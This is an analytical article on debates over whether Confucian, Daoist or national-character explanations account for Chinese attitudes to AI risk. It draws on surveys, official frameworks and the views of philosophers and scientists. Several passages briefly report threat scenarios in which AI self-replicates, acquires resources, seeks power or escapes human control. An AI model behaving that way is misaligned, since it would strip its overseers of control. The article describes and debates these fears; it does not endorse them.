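# Critiques of Cultural and Orientalist Explanations of Chinese Attitudes to AI Risk

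## What is to be explained: Chinese attitudes to AI catastrophe

Cultural explanations of Chinese attitudes to AI risk hold that people in China worry less than people in the West about disaster from artificial intelligence because of old features of Chinese civilisation, such as Confucian ethics, Daoist ideas about nature, or a national cast of mind. Critics answer that these explanations treat 1.4 billion people as if they all thought alike, revive a Western habit of describing Asia as the West's opposite, and overlook politics and money. Both sides start from the observation that people in China worry less, which Vivian Wang, a correspondent in Beijing, raised in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). "Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity or come close to it.

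Vivian Wang's article, published in March 2026, opens with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. After a fake video of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise spread online, Hollywood writers and filmmakers said their jobs were fast becoming obsolete. In China, shares in short-video companies surged, and the director Jia Zhangke made a short film with the tool and wrote that he was not worried about technology replacing movies. Wang then gives survey figures showing that 69 percent of people in China said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Other writers have since repeated these figures.

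She gave three reasons, none drawn from ancient philosophy: people already use AI products every day, the government promotes AI and may be silencing pessimists, and groundbreaking change feels normal in a country that has modernised within a few decades. The Star's *The East-West AI divide* (2026), an abridged reprint published in Malaysia a month later, lacks the passages on censored posts and on the ban on independent labour unions. Its new title reframes a question about China as a contrast between East and West.

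The figures come from an academic survey by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with at least 1,000 respondents in each country and samples that matched the adult population by age, gender and region. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG was their partner and paid part of the cost, so journalists call it "the KPMG survey". According to the full report, KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the researchers asked people how the benefits of AI compared with the risks for them personally. The 69 percent includes everyone who thought the benefits outweighed the risks, whether slightly or strongly.

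These results do not mean that Chinese respondents are calm about catastrophe. Sixty-seven percent were at least moderately concerned about bad outcomes from AI, the lowest share in any of the 47 countries, and job loss was their top worry or tied for it. The researchers' list of thirteen possible harms included neither human extinction nor loss of human control. A person can find AI useful on balance and also fear that it will one day escape control, and the headline figures do not show how many Chinese people, or Americans, hold both views.

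### The terms of the dispute

AI catastrophe means harm from AI on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. Some authors call this "existential risk". Unemployment, fraud and deepfakes fall outside the definition, even when they do great damage. The distinction matters when reading Chinese sources because an official can be alarmed about AI without mentioning human extinction. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026 that does not mention it, as Thorbecke (2026) observes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*. Chen's top concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability, followed by cyber threats to sensitive and personal information.

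A cultural explanation is the claim that inherited philosophy, religion or national character is the main cause of Chinese attitudes to AI risk. A critic can reject this claim and still accept that culture has some influence. One example of a cultural explanation appears in the AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Lily Kuo. The summary contrasts a Chinese cultural view of AI as part of nature with the apocalyptic views of the West. Kuo's own opening lines give a different reason for confidence, state power, which would apply even in a country without a Daoist tradition. If an AI went rogue, she writes, Beijing could respond by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and hauling in those responsible.

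Confucianism and Daoism come up repeatedly in these accounts. Confucianism is a tradition of ethical and political thought that goes back to Confucius (551–479 BCE) and centres on the duties that come with human relationships, the cultivation of character, and good government. Daoism is both a philosophy, associated with the texts *Laozi* and *Zhuangzi*, and an organised religion with priests and temples. Its philosophers recommend living in accord with the Dao, the "way" of nature, and not forcing things.

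Critics use "essentialism" to mean treating a group as having one fixed nature that explains what its members think and do, as when someone attributes a German engineer's careful work to the orderliness of Germans. "Orientalism", in the sense that the literary scholar Edward Said gave the word in his 1978 book of that name, refers to Western ways of describing "the East" as a single, timeless opposite of the West. A cultural explanation can avoid both. For example, a historian might show that a particular group of Chinese engineers took their view of machines from a particular set of books, which would explain the view by culture without assuming a fixed national nature. The critics argue that popular cultural explanations are seldom this careful.

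### Four things that need separate explanations

"Chinese attitudes" can refer to what the public thinks of AI in general, what philosophers and scientists think about AI catastrophe, official policy, or the safety work of AI companies. Writers often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another, which causes much of the confusion in the debate.

The survey figures cover the general public, and expert opinion looks different. Zhao Tingyang, a prominent philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that giving AI human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake" (quoted in Bertrand 2026, *What's left for us after AI?*). Bertrand's newsletter essay offers a cultural explanation in which the Western AI debate grows from "the same cultural soil" and Chinese thinkers approach the thinking machine from a different starting point. That may be right, but Zhao still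 sees a serious danger. Chinese scientists and policy advisers have also organised around AI risk. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest 2025) describes the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer 2025) finds growing concern about loss of control in a document that sets out how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

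The party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, sets official policy. President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this remark in a collection of Chinese statements in favour of international coordination. The memo was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superhuman AI. In September, National Technical Committee 260, a cybersecurity standards body, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee writes in the preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency as models learn and improve themselves, and that people should be vigilant about whether the technology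 will outrun human foresight and control. The framework is non-binding guidance, but regulators can assess companies against it, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

In the same weeks, the Chinese government dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering". Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing saw the calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. A government can distrust the people who give a warning and still plan for the danger they describe, but a reader who knows only about the dismissal will think that China does not believe in the risk.

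Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, questioned whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American developers were debating, according to Thorbecke's column. The column also cites a paper in which Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and colleagues warn that the behaviour of AI agents (systems that act with some autonomy) can be "untrustworthy". Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can rely on American work on security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). If Chorzempa is right, a laboratory could publish little on safety even if its founder took catastrophe seriously.

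An explanation of public opinion need not explain policy. For example, the first version of the safety framework appeared in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its drafters wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), summarises the passage. Two months after the framework appeared, Gillespie and colleagues began a survey in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

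A Daoist acceptance of change could at best explain public opinion, including the 69 percent, but not official policy. The framework's drafters inherited the same classics as the respondents, so if that inheritance stops people from imagining a contest between humans and machines, it should have stopped the drafters too. A defender of the cultural explanation could reply that the drafters borrowed the scenario from Western researchers, or that regulators are supposed to list dangers. Either reply may be true, but each explains the policy by something other than heritage.

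Official worry about AI may be one reason some people in China are calm about it, a connection we would miss if we explained their attitudes by a shared national outlook. Some Chinese parents told Vivian Wang that they were comfortable with their children using AI toys because they believed the government would not permit the models to produce anything harmful.

Asking where China's doomers are treats Western alarm as the normal case, but that alarm has causes too. Jordan Schneider, editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk, suggested to Thompson that the science fiction Western AI developers read when they were young has deeply shaped them. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said that Americans fit each new development into a story about approaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches human experts across the board),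 whereas China's political leaders have not been drawn to that conclusion for years in the same way. On the survey question, at least, China accounts for most of the gap between the two countries. Its figure is 27 points above the overall figure of 42 percent, while the American figure is 7 points below it. Nigeria's figure, at 74 percent, is higher than China's.

### Why the cause matters

If Chinese attitudes to AI catastrophe came from ancient philosophy, such as the *Zhuangzi*, they would change slowly, if at all, but a new law, a treaty or a bad accident could change them if they came from incentives, such as what regulators gain by acting or what companies lose by delay.

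The difference matters for American policy. Thompson describes an argument he often hears about AI safety: the United States ought to slow down but cannot unless China does, and China will not, so the United States cannot. The argument depends on the claim that China will not slow down. People who attribute Chinese calm to a civilisation's temperament have reason to think this refusal is close to permanent. If the calm comes from commercial competition, or from Xu's suspicion that Chinese models are too far behind to be dangerous yet, it could end within a few years, and an agreement becomes worth attempting.

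Diplomats face a similar problem. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, starts from the same two survey figures as Vivian Wang and attributes the lack of public resistance to "control, not consent". She warns that negotiators who treat Beijing's stated priorities as the full range of Chinese concerns risk strengthening the system that suppresses the others. A negotiator who believed that Chinese people do not have these other concerns would not see this risk.

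The contrast between slow-changing culture and fast-changing incentives is easy to exaggerate, because political systems can keep the same incentives in place for generations and people reinterpret old texts when it suits them. Still, the attitudes the survey measured are not fixed. In Brazil, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks fell from 71 percent in 2022 to 44 percent in 2024, according to KPMG, and inherited philosophies do not change that much in two years.

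### A small literature

Few authors have written directly about whether culture explains Chinese attitudes to AI catastrophe. The claim that it does appears mostly in journalism, newsletters and passing remarks, and much of the criticism comes from scholars writing on the related subjects of AI ethics, privacy, human rights and the supposed "AI race" between the United States and China.

Their arguments do not all apply equally well to attitudes to AI catastrophe. The law professor Lao Dongyan, as Yaqiu Wang recounts, criticised the use of facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. Her case is evidence against the claim that Chinese culture has no place for privacy, but it is not evidence of what she or her readers think about human extinction. The objection that "Chinese culture" is too varied to act as a single cause applies more readily, because it does not depend on which attitude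 the culture is supposed to have caused.

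## The cultural explanation as its proponents state it

The fullest case for the cultural explanation is Bing Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine. Song directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, the think tank that publishes Noema, and edited a book in which Chinese philosophers write about AI. She asks why existential risks from AI and other new technologies have caused much less panic in China than in the West. She points to three ideas that she sees as shared by Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism: humans are not the centre of the universe, change is normal, and a good society begins with people working on their own character.

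### Bing Song's three ideas

Song argues that all three traditions reject anthropocentrism, the view that humans stand apart from and above the rest of nature. The *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, an ancient classic that both Confucians and Daoists draw on, describes a trinity of heaven, earth and humanity in which people flourish only if they follow the laws of nature. Buddhists teach that all sentient beings are equal and that humans are just one kind. On this view, a more capable machine would not take first place from humans, because they never held it. Song adds that people have always lived with beings that surpass them in some ways. Daoist teaching includes many immortals, so an AI could be one more "super-being", and some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AIs as possible companions or friends.

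Bertrand describes the same mechanism from the Western side. He notes that Westerners named their species *Homo sapiens*, "wise man", and argues that if intelligence is what makes people human, a more intelligent machine threatens their identity. He thinks this assumption explains much of Western anxiety about AI, and that Chinese tradition never made intelligence the core of being human.

This could explain why someone does not mind humans losing first place. It less clearly explains calm about extinction, since people who see themselves as one species among many can still object to dying out. Song herself draws a cautious lesson from the same idea. She writes that AI is not a "natural" development, so respect for natural ways of life means guiding and sometimes suppressing it, as many philosophers in China advocate. She also says that the human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly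 industrialising China. If so, the absence of that outlook can hardly explain any calm among the Chinese public.

Song also argues that Chinese culture readily accepts uncertainty and change. She reads the *I Ching* as teaching, above all, that the universe changes constantly. Confucians took from it a duty to anticipate and manage change, and the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi taught people to adapt and avoid rigidity. Buddhists hold that the world we perceive is impermanent and in some sense an illusion, so changes in it matter less. Someone who grew up with these ideas might see an unpredictable future with machines as ordinary life and start adapting to it. In the West, by contrast, belief in fixed moral and natural laws makes the fluidity of technology feel threatening, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Confucian Commonsense Meets the AI Revolution*.

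Song illustrates the Chinese attitude by quoting Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary who translated the *I Ching*: "There is no situation without a way out." This is a sensible attitude to losing a job, or even a war, but human extinction has no way out, so the maxim can only comfort people who already believe that extinction will not happen.

Self-cultivation, the lifelong effort to become a better person through restraint and introspection, is less closely connected with calm. Song writes that many Chinese philosophers respond to talk of existential risk by looking inward. On this view, humans may be "the crux of the problem", and will not create morally sound AI unless they are ethically responsible themselves. She does not explain how this reduces alarm. Perhaps people fear a machine less when they think the danger lies in its makers, whom they can hope to improve. But someone with a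 low opinion of those makers could equally conclude there is more to fear.

Song is cautious about causes, saying that her three ideas "help explain" the difference between China and the West. Rejecting anthropocentrism is "probably" one reason for it, and accepting change is "perhaps" another. She writes mainly about philosophers, most of them trained in the three traditions, and reports that many worry about the loss of human autonomy, free will and purpose. Confucian scholars seem to her the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family bonds at the foundation of Confucianism. In places, though, she generalizes from these philosophers to "the Chinese" or "the East", without a survey or interviews to show that the wider public reasons as they do.

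### Three claims of rising strength

Writers who connect Chinese philosophy with AI make claims that vary widely in strength. The weakest is that the philosophy offers useful concepts for thinking about AI. A stronger claim is that it shapes how some thinkers reason. The strongest, and the only one that is a cultural explanation in the full sense, is that it causes the attitudes of a whole nation and the conduct of its companies.

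To show that a tradition offers resources, a writer needs only a text and a good argument based on it, however many people in China have read the text. Daniel Bell, a political theorist at the University of Hong Kong, makes this kind of claim in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (2026). He calls China's mainstream political culture "Confucian Communism" because the system is officially Marxist but increasingly looks to Confucian values for legitimacy. He says the two traditions provide "rich resources" for designing machines. Confucians would welcome self-driving cars because passengers could talk to people they love, and communists because passengers could paint or write. A robot that looks after old people should perhaps be ugly, so that they do not become attached to it. A Confucian would accept an AI teacher only where no human teacher is available.

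Bell's proposals would be worth considering even if nobody in China had thought of them, and he says people outside China can consider them too. His essay is about design, and he does not discuss AI catastrophe in it, so citing it to explain Chinese calm about extinction misuses it.

To show that a tradition shapes some thinkers' reasoning, one needs to know what they have written about AI, which older ideas they rely on and, ideally, whether they would have reached a different conclusion without those ideas. There is a fair amount of such writing. An excerpt from the book *Machine Decision Is Not Final* (Big Think, 2025) reports that the philosophers Li Chenyang and Yao Zhongqiu find a place for AIs in the Confucian ethic of "graded love", under which people owe most to their families but also something to other creatures. Another philosopher, Gai Fei, points to Daoist alchemists who swallowed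 crystals and metals, hoping to gain a metallic, immortal body. Song's essay is most persuasive as a report on thinkers like these, though a philosopher may come to like AI first and then look for a classical text to support that view.

The causal claim needs much more evidence. A researcher would have to measure how many people in China hold the relevant beliefs, then show that they worry less about AI catastrophe than Chinese people of similar age, income and trust in the government who do not hold them. Similar effects should appear in other places with a Confucian heritage, such as South Korea and Taiwan. To explain a company's conduct, a researcher would want minutes or interviews showing that the philosophy changed a decision. Song cites no evidence of this kind.

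The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* describes a talk in which a Professor Zhang argued that philosophers' disdain for technology did not hold back its development in any dynastic period. Song endorsed the point, saying that the philosophies of ancient China did not seem to inhibit its technologies. If philosophers' hostility had so little effect on inventors then, we need evidence that philosophers who favor technology have a large effect on engineers and consumers now.

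### Confucius and the Enlightenment in AI principles

In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne (2021) attribute differences between official Chinese and European AI documents to culture. They compare eight principles from a Chinese national committee with seven requirements from a European Union expert group. Both lists cover fairness, privacy and safety, but the wording differs. The European group says that AI must be fair, while the Chinese committee asks developers to eliminate prejudice and discrimination as much as possible. On fairness, the European group wants to protect people in specific groups, such as women or the disabled, while the Chinese committee wants to upgrade all industries and reduce regional disparities.

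Fung and Etienne trace the Chinese wording to the Confucian ideals of virtuous government and social harmony. They trace the European wording to the Enlightenment, which championed individual reason and rights, and to Europe's memory of totalitarian rule. This is plausible, but they also say that China and the EU have very different political systems. Because the two differ in both heritage and government, comparing them cannot show which difference produced the wording. Principles from Taiwan or South Korea, which share much of China's Confucian heritage but hold competitive elections, would make a better test.

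Fung and Etienne also give several reasons why the Chinese public fears AI less, one of which is Confucianism. They argue that it teaches people to trust and respect the heads of the family and the state, and that economic growth has strengthened that trust. Chinese media coverage of AI is mostly favourable, following the national strategy. Because mainland China was largely closed to the outside world before the 1980s, its readers missed cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction that combines high technology with social collapse, as in *Blade Runner*. They write that the Chinese population has had "little appetite" for pondering existential risk since the early 1990s, but they cite no survey. The remark follows a description of forty years of growth, private business and foreign travel, which suggests that prosperity is at least as much a cause as Confucianism.

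Japan complicates Fung and Etienne's account. They describe it as having a similar Buddhist and Confucian culture, yet the Japanese have relatively low trust in their government and produced *Akira*, a cyberpunk classic about a ruined future. So in Japan the shared heritage did not produce the trust that is supposed to explain Chinese optimism about AI. The Japanese are still relatively optimistic about AI, but Fung and Etienne attribute this to a practical cause, long familiarity with robots in factories and health care.

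The same kind of explanation is applied to companies. In *Contextualizing China's AI Governance*, Jing Cheng connects industry pledges of "self-discipline", one of them backed by 105 companies, media organisations and industry alliances, with the old ideal of self-cultivation. In a newspaper column, *China's Confucian AI vs America's oligarchic version*, Lo (2026) credits Chinese officials and bosses with a sense of social responsibility towards citizens and workers. But pledges are evidence of the language companies choose, and Cheng warns that without follow-up and monitoring such documents are likely to produce "empty talk". Companies in many countries also prefer self-regulation to being regulated, whatever their philosophy.

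### "Civilizational" accounts in the press

Journalists tend to drop the academic hedges. After hundreds of mostly Western intellectuals called for a ban or moratorium on artificial superintelligence, Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, wrote in Asia Times that China's underlying motivation is "less ideological than civilizational". He says Westerners suffer from "Promethean guilt", a fear that unrestrained invention leads to disaster, which runs from *Frankenstein* to the Manhattan Project, while Chinese thinkers, drawing on Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, have long seen intelligence as a continuum within nature. This is the causal claim, because Krikke uses the contrast to explain how the Chinese state treats AI.

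But Krikke also says that Chinese calm reflects confidence that the institutions which steered industrialisation can manage AI too. People could gain that confidence from watching the past forty years, without any influence from Laozi. The article does not separate the two causes. It quotes a modern Confucian philosopher, Tu Weiming, but no Chinese official or engineer.

Dreyer (2026), in *Whose AI Will Rule The World?*, asks why the Chinese seem more optimistic than the Americans, and goes back some 3,500 years to the first Chinese writing, on oracle bones. He thinks the written language carries a "civilizational source code" in which each person belongs to a larger network of thought and action, and that this makes it deeply compatible with digital networks. But a likeness between a script and such networks does not show what its readers think about AI. If the script produced optimism,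 readers of Chinese in Taiwan should be optimistic too.

In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* (2026), Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School traces Chinese confidence in technology to the country's modern history rather than to the classics. The reformer Kang Youwei, who saw foreign powers carve up China in the late nineteenth century, wrote that its weakness had "nothing to do with philosophy" and that it needed machinery and a navy. Deng Xiaoping prescribed much the same a century later, and most citizens saw tangible progress as a result. Bequelin also points out that the Chinese word for "artificial" combines the characters for "person" and "work", so "artificial intelligence" suggests something made by people and does not sound unnatural. These influences are cultural in the everyday sense, but the main causes are specific historical events.

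### The "Chinese mindset"

Some people who work on AI safety appeal directly to national character. In 2023 a writer living in China posted an assessment of the country's AI safety community on an online forum popular with Western researchers. After more than five years of effort by Chinese effective altruists, the writer saw no real field and knew of only one group doing technical work on alignment, which its founder funded personally. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supported much of the Western work on AI safety. The writer called the concept of effective altruism "foreign and repulsive to the Chinese mindset", and as evidence reported hearing Chinese people describe an American's wish to go to college to change the world as childishly naive.

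This causal claim about a whole nation is based on conversations. It concerns altruism, which is different from calm about catastrophe. In the discussion below the post, the same writer said that AI safety was not even a weird idea in China and that people were generally receptive to it.

The post also gives a cause unrelated to mindset. The main reason the writer could find for the missing field was a lack of people able to work in both the Western effective altruist community and the Chinese technical one. Money also mattered. When the writer raised AI risk with coworkers, they most often said that it sounded really interesting and that they would consider changing jobs if a company working on the problem paid a lot.

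## The objection that China has no single view of AI

Critics who make the charge of essentialism deny that there is a single "Chinese mindset". They argue that China has several old traditions of thought, which disagree about technology, and that each is rich enough to give some readers reasons for alarm about AI and others reasons for calm. So we cannot tell what someone thinks about AI just from knowing that she grew up with Confucian or Daoist ideas, and an explanation that names only the tradition leaves out whatever led her to her view.

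### Old quarrels about machines

The Mohists, followers of the thinker Mozi (fifth century BCE), disagreed with the Confucians about invention. Confucians admired people who passed on old learning without creating anything new. The Mohists sided with the craftsmen and argued forcefully against this ideal, according to the book excerpt in Big Think. Not all later Confucians distrusted invention, either. Shen Kuo, an eleventh-century scholar who recorded advances in physics, mathematics and medicine, saw no contradiction between technology and the teachings of Confucius.

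Specialists disagree even about the Mohists. At a 2020 Berggruen Institute workshop, the historian of science Zhang Baichun said that Mohist scholars, like Daoist and Confucian ones, were apprehensive about new machines. The Daoist Zhuangzi disapproved of a device for drawing water from a well because he thought that ingenious devices go with "a scheming mind". At the same workshop, Gai Fei drew a much more positive lesson from Daoism, close to Song's point about immortals. She said that supernatural beings in Chinese mythology may bless people who treat them well, and that Daoists believe humans can become deities too.

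Philosophers who write about AI today are just as divided. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, describes two who draw on Daoism. Li Chenyang holds that Daoists see no sharp line between humans and other things, so our future may lie in merging with advanced AI. Robin Wang holds that AI cannot grasp *ziran*, the spontaneity that she considers the most powerful way for a human to act. Confucians disagree as well. Li thinks Confucianism can allow for AIs as moral agents, but Gan Chunsong is wary of AI because he thinks people become fully human through learning, including its joys, its frustrations and the bond between teacher and pupil, and lose this when they leave the work to an AI. His worry is consistent with Song's remark that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed about AI in family life and the care of the elderly.

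Song's remark is only indirect evidence about attitudes to AI catastrophe, because a Confucian who dreads robot carers may never have thought about human extinction. Zhao Tingyang, the philosopher who called giving AI human values a possibly suicidal mistake, addresses catastrophe directly in an essay that Ding summarises in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*. Zhao treats superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as an existential risk. He wants engineers to build a kind of bomb into AI systems that destroys any system that tries to change its own programming.

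Zhao's political remedy is *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an old idea from the Chinese classics of a political order that includes the whole world. Zhou explains in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao* that Zhao believes only such an order could manage the risks of technology, because it could limit dangerous behaviour everywhere. In a recommendation for a book on superintelligence, which Fudan University (2026) published in June, Zhao warned that every proposed response might fail. His example shows that someone can know the classics well, use them to think about AI, and still be afraid of it, though one philosopher's alarm does not refute a claim about what most people think.

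Writers have also used the same heritage to explain opposite facts. Many people blame Daoist and Confucian thought for holding back Chinese technology in the past, a view Zhang disputed at the workshop. Others now cite those traditions to explain why people in China welcome new technology. If the same heritage fits both reluctance and enthusiasm, some other factor must explain why one occurs rather than the other.

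### "East" and "West" in AI ethics

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, extend the objection from "China" to "the East". They examine why Europe and North America find it hard to cooperate with East Asia on AI, so their argument applies to attitudes to catastrophe only by extension. They think people underestimate how much misunderstandings damage trust and overestimate how much fundamental disagreements do.

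They say the terms "Eastern" and "Western" are more a product of colonisation than an accurate description of diverse nations, though they use both as shorthand. Chinese, Japanese and Korean philosophers differ from one another in important ways, and Western philosophy has changed a great deal over time. They also object that claims about how "Eastern" and "Western" values affect AI often lack empirical evidence.

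ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues use privacy as their main example. Many people in the West believe that the Chinese value privacy less and that Chinese rules on personal data are therefore lax. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that the United States and Europe understand and regulate privacy differently, so there is no single Western standard to compare with China's. Chinese scholars and policymakers have repeatedly stressed data privacy in their work on AI, and in November 2019 the Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps that failed to meet standards on personal data. The bans show that the state will protect people's data from companies, but not how far it will limit its own access.

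Their other example is China's social credit system, which was a collection of separate schemes, with most of the scores coming from financial institutions. Many of the measures were meant to tackle problems such as fraud and corruption in local government. Western journalists have described the system as a single score that the government gives to each of its 1.4 billion citizens. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues say there are likely to be genuine reasons for concern about the system. Still, some observers had taken the inaccurate description as proof that Chinese culture has profoundly different values.

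Language makes such mistakes more likely, because Chinese researchers usually read English and few Western researchers read Chinese. In its 2017 plan for AI, the Chinese government said it wanted China to become "a primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Some translators wrote "the world's primary" centre, and Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that China planned to "dominate the industries of AI". Someone who cannot read Chinese could also conclude that nobody in China worries about AI, because the people who worry write about it in Chinese.

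As evidence of common ground, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point to the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation, issued in 2019. Under these principles, as under similar lists elsewhere, AI should benefit all humankind, be as fair and transparent as possible, and respect "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights". But similar wording is weak evidence that countries share values, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that nations may interpret and rank the same principles differently. One of these colleagues, the scientist Zeng Yi, was also the leading author of the Beijing principles, according to Zhu (2022) in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*. The overlap may therefore partly reflect the outlook of drafters who work closely with foreign colleagues.

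The Beijing list also includes a less familiar call to "optimize symbiosis" between humans and AI, which Zhu traces to the traditional Chinese idea of harmony. In this case, an old idea does seem to have influenced an official text. Zeng has called human-centred principles somewhat short-sighted, because future AIs might become conscious or count as moral agents.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expect China and the West to keep disagreeing deeply over the relationship between the individual, society and the state, over how closely the civil, private and military sectors work together, and over particular social policies. They write that it would be naive to assume that all major ethical principles for AI can be shared in full. Much of what they concede is about how countries are governed, and a critic of cultural explanations can easily accept it. They say little about catastrophe. They suggest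 that countries might find it easier to begin by agreeing on dangers to avoid, since people everywhere value safety and security, but they cite no evidence that people everywhere see AI as such a danger.

### What Chinese scholars and internet users worry about

Zhu, a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, tested the idea of a distinctively Chinese AI ethics by reading what Chinese academics had published. Zhu searched the main Chinese academic database for "AI ethics" in leading social science journals from 2011 to 2020 and found 328 results, nearly all from 2020. Zhu removed the irrelevant articles, read the remaining 262 line by line, and recorded the problems, examples and solutions in them.

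Privacy came up most often, with a count of 99, followed by inequality with 95 and threats to human agency with 88. The human agency category included whether an AI could be a moral agent and what would happen if AI reached a "singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. Unemployment had a count of only 41. Many scholars also worried about national security and feared that AI would speed up an arms race or help start wars. Zhu concludes that Chinese scholars have mostly the same concerns as foreign scholars about the AI systems already in use.

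The review gives the cultural explanation some support on the long-term future. Scholars who wrote about very advanced AI split into two schools, one that wanted to keep humans at the centre of ethics and one that questioned this. Most of the second school said that Eastern heritage leads to a different view of how humans and AI should relate, and Zhu gives Song as an example of this school. The cultural explanation is therefore one side of an argument among Chinese scholars, which makes it hard to treat as a description of how all of them think.

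Only seven of the 262 articles in Zhu's sample had an author from the hard sciences, so the review offers little evidence about the people who build AI. The articles also dealt mostly with foreign scandals. They mentioned Google 41 times and Facebook 32 times, but ByteDance, the most frequently mentioned Chinese company, only eight times. Zhu could not tell whether scholars avoided domestic cases or journals rejected articles about them.

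Chinese scholars also borrow heavily from abroad. Di Toro finds that most Chinese essays on AI ethics refer very often to Western philosophy, while European and North American authors show very little interest in Confucianism or Buddhism. Zhu found 110 articles that cited ethical guidelines. More than half of them cited documents from the European Union, and only 28 cited guidelines from the Chinese government. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from American science fiction, appeared 37 times, more often than any Chinese document. When an article draws on both Chinese and Western sources, it is hard to tell which of them led to its conclusion.

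Ordinary internet users seem to worry about different things from academics. Mao (2022), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, summarises a study with Kristin Shi-Kupfer of posts on two platforms. On WeChat, most authors came from universities, the media or industry, and they wrote mainly about responsibility, privacy and bias. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, most were members of the public or individual IT professionals, and they were more concerned about society as a whole, especially the future of humanity. Mao attributes these concerns partly to science fiction, much of it American, and says they contradict the widely held view that Chinese people are more positive about digital technology.

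But people who choose to write about AI ethics are probably more worried than those who do not. Zhu mentions another study of Chinese online opinion, which found mostly talk of AI's economic potential and little critical debate.

### Scientists and sceptics

Three of the Chinese scientists who have spoken most about AI safety disagree about what the danger is and what to do about it. The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes their views. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects that by about 2045 AIs will be able to do anything humans can, and much faster. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on developing models larger than GPT-4. He has also said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear, meaning they should speed up work on defences and let AI keep improving.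 He hopes AI will become a "guardian" of human civilisation.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He believes that a truly intelligent machine cannot obey people completely, and he warns of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

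All three take the danger seriously, but their shared heritage does not explain why one signed a call for a pause and another wants safety to keep pace with capability. Public statements in China require some care to interpret, since prominent people generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines. But most of these statements were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners.

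Other experts distrust such warnings. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Zhang's own university, argues that experts build a story about risk first and look for technical threats afterwards, and that whoever defines the risk gains power over the technology. This argument against alarm is about power and would make just as much sense outside China.

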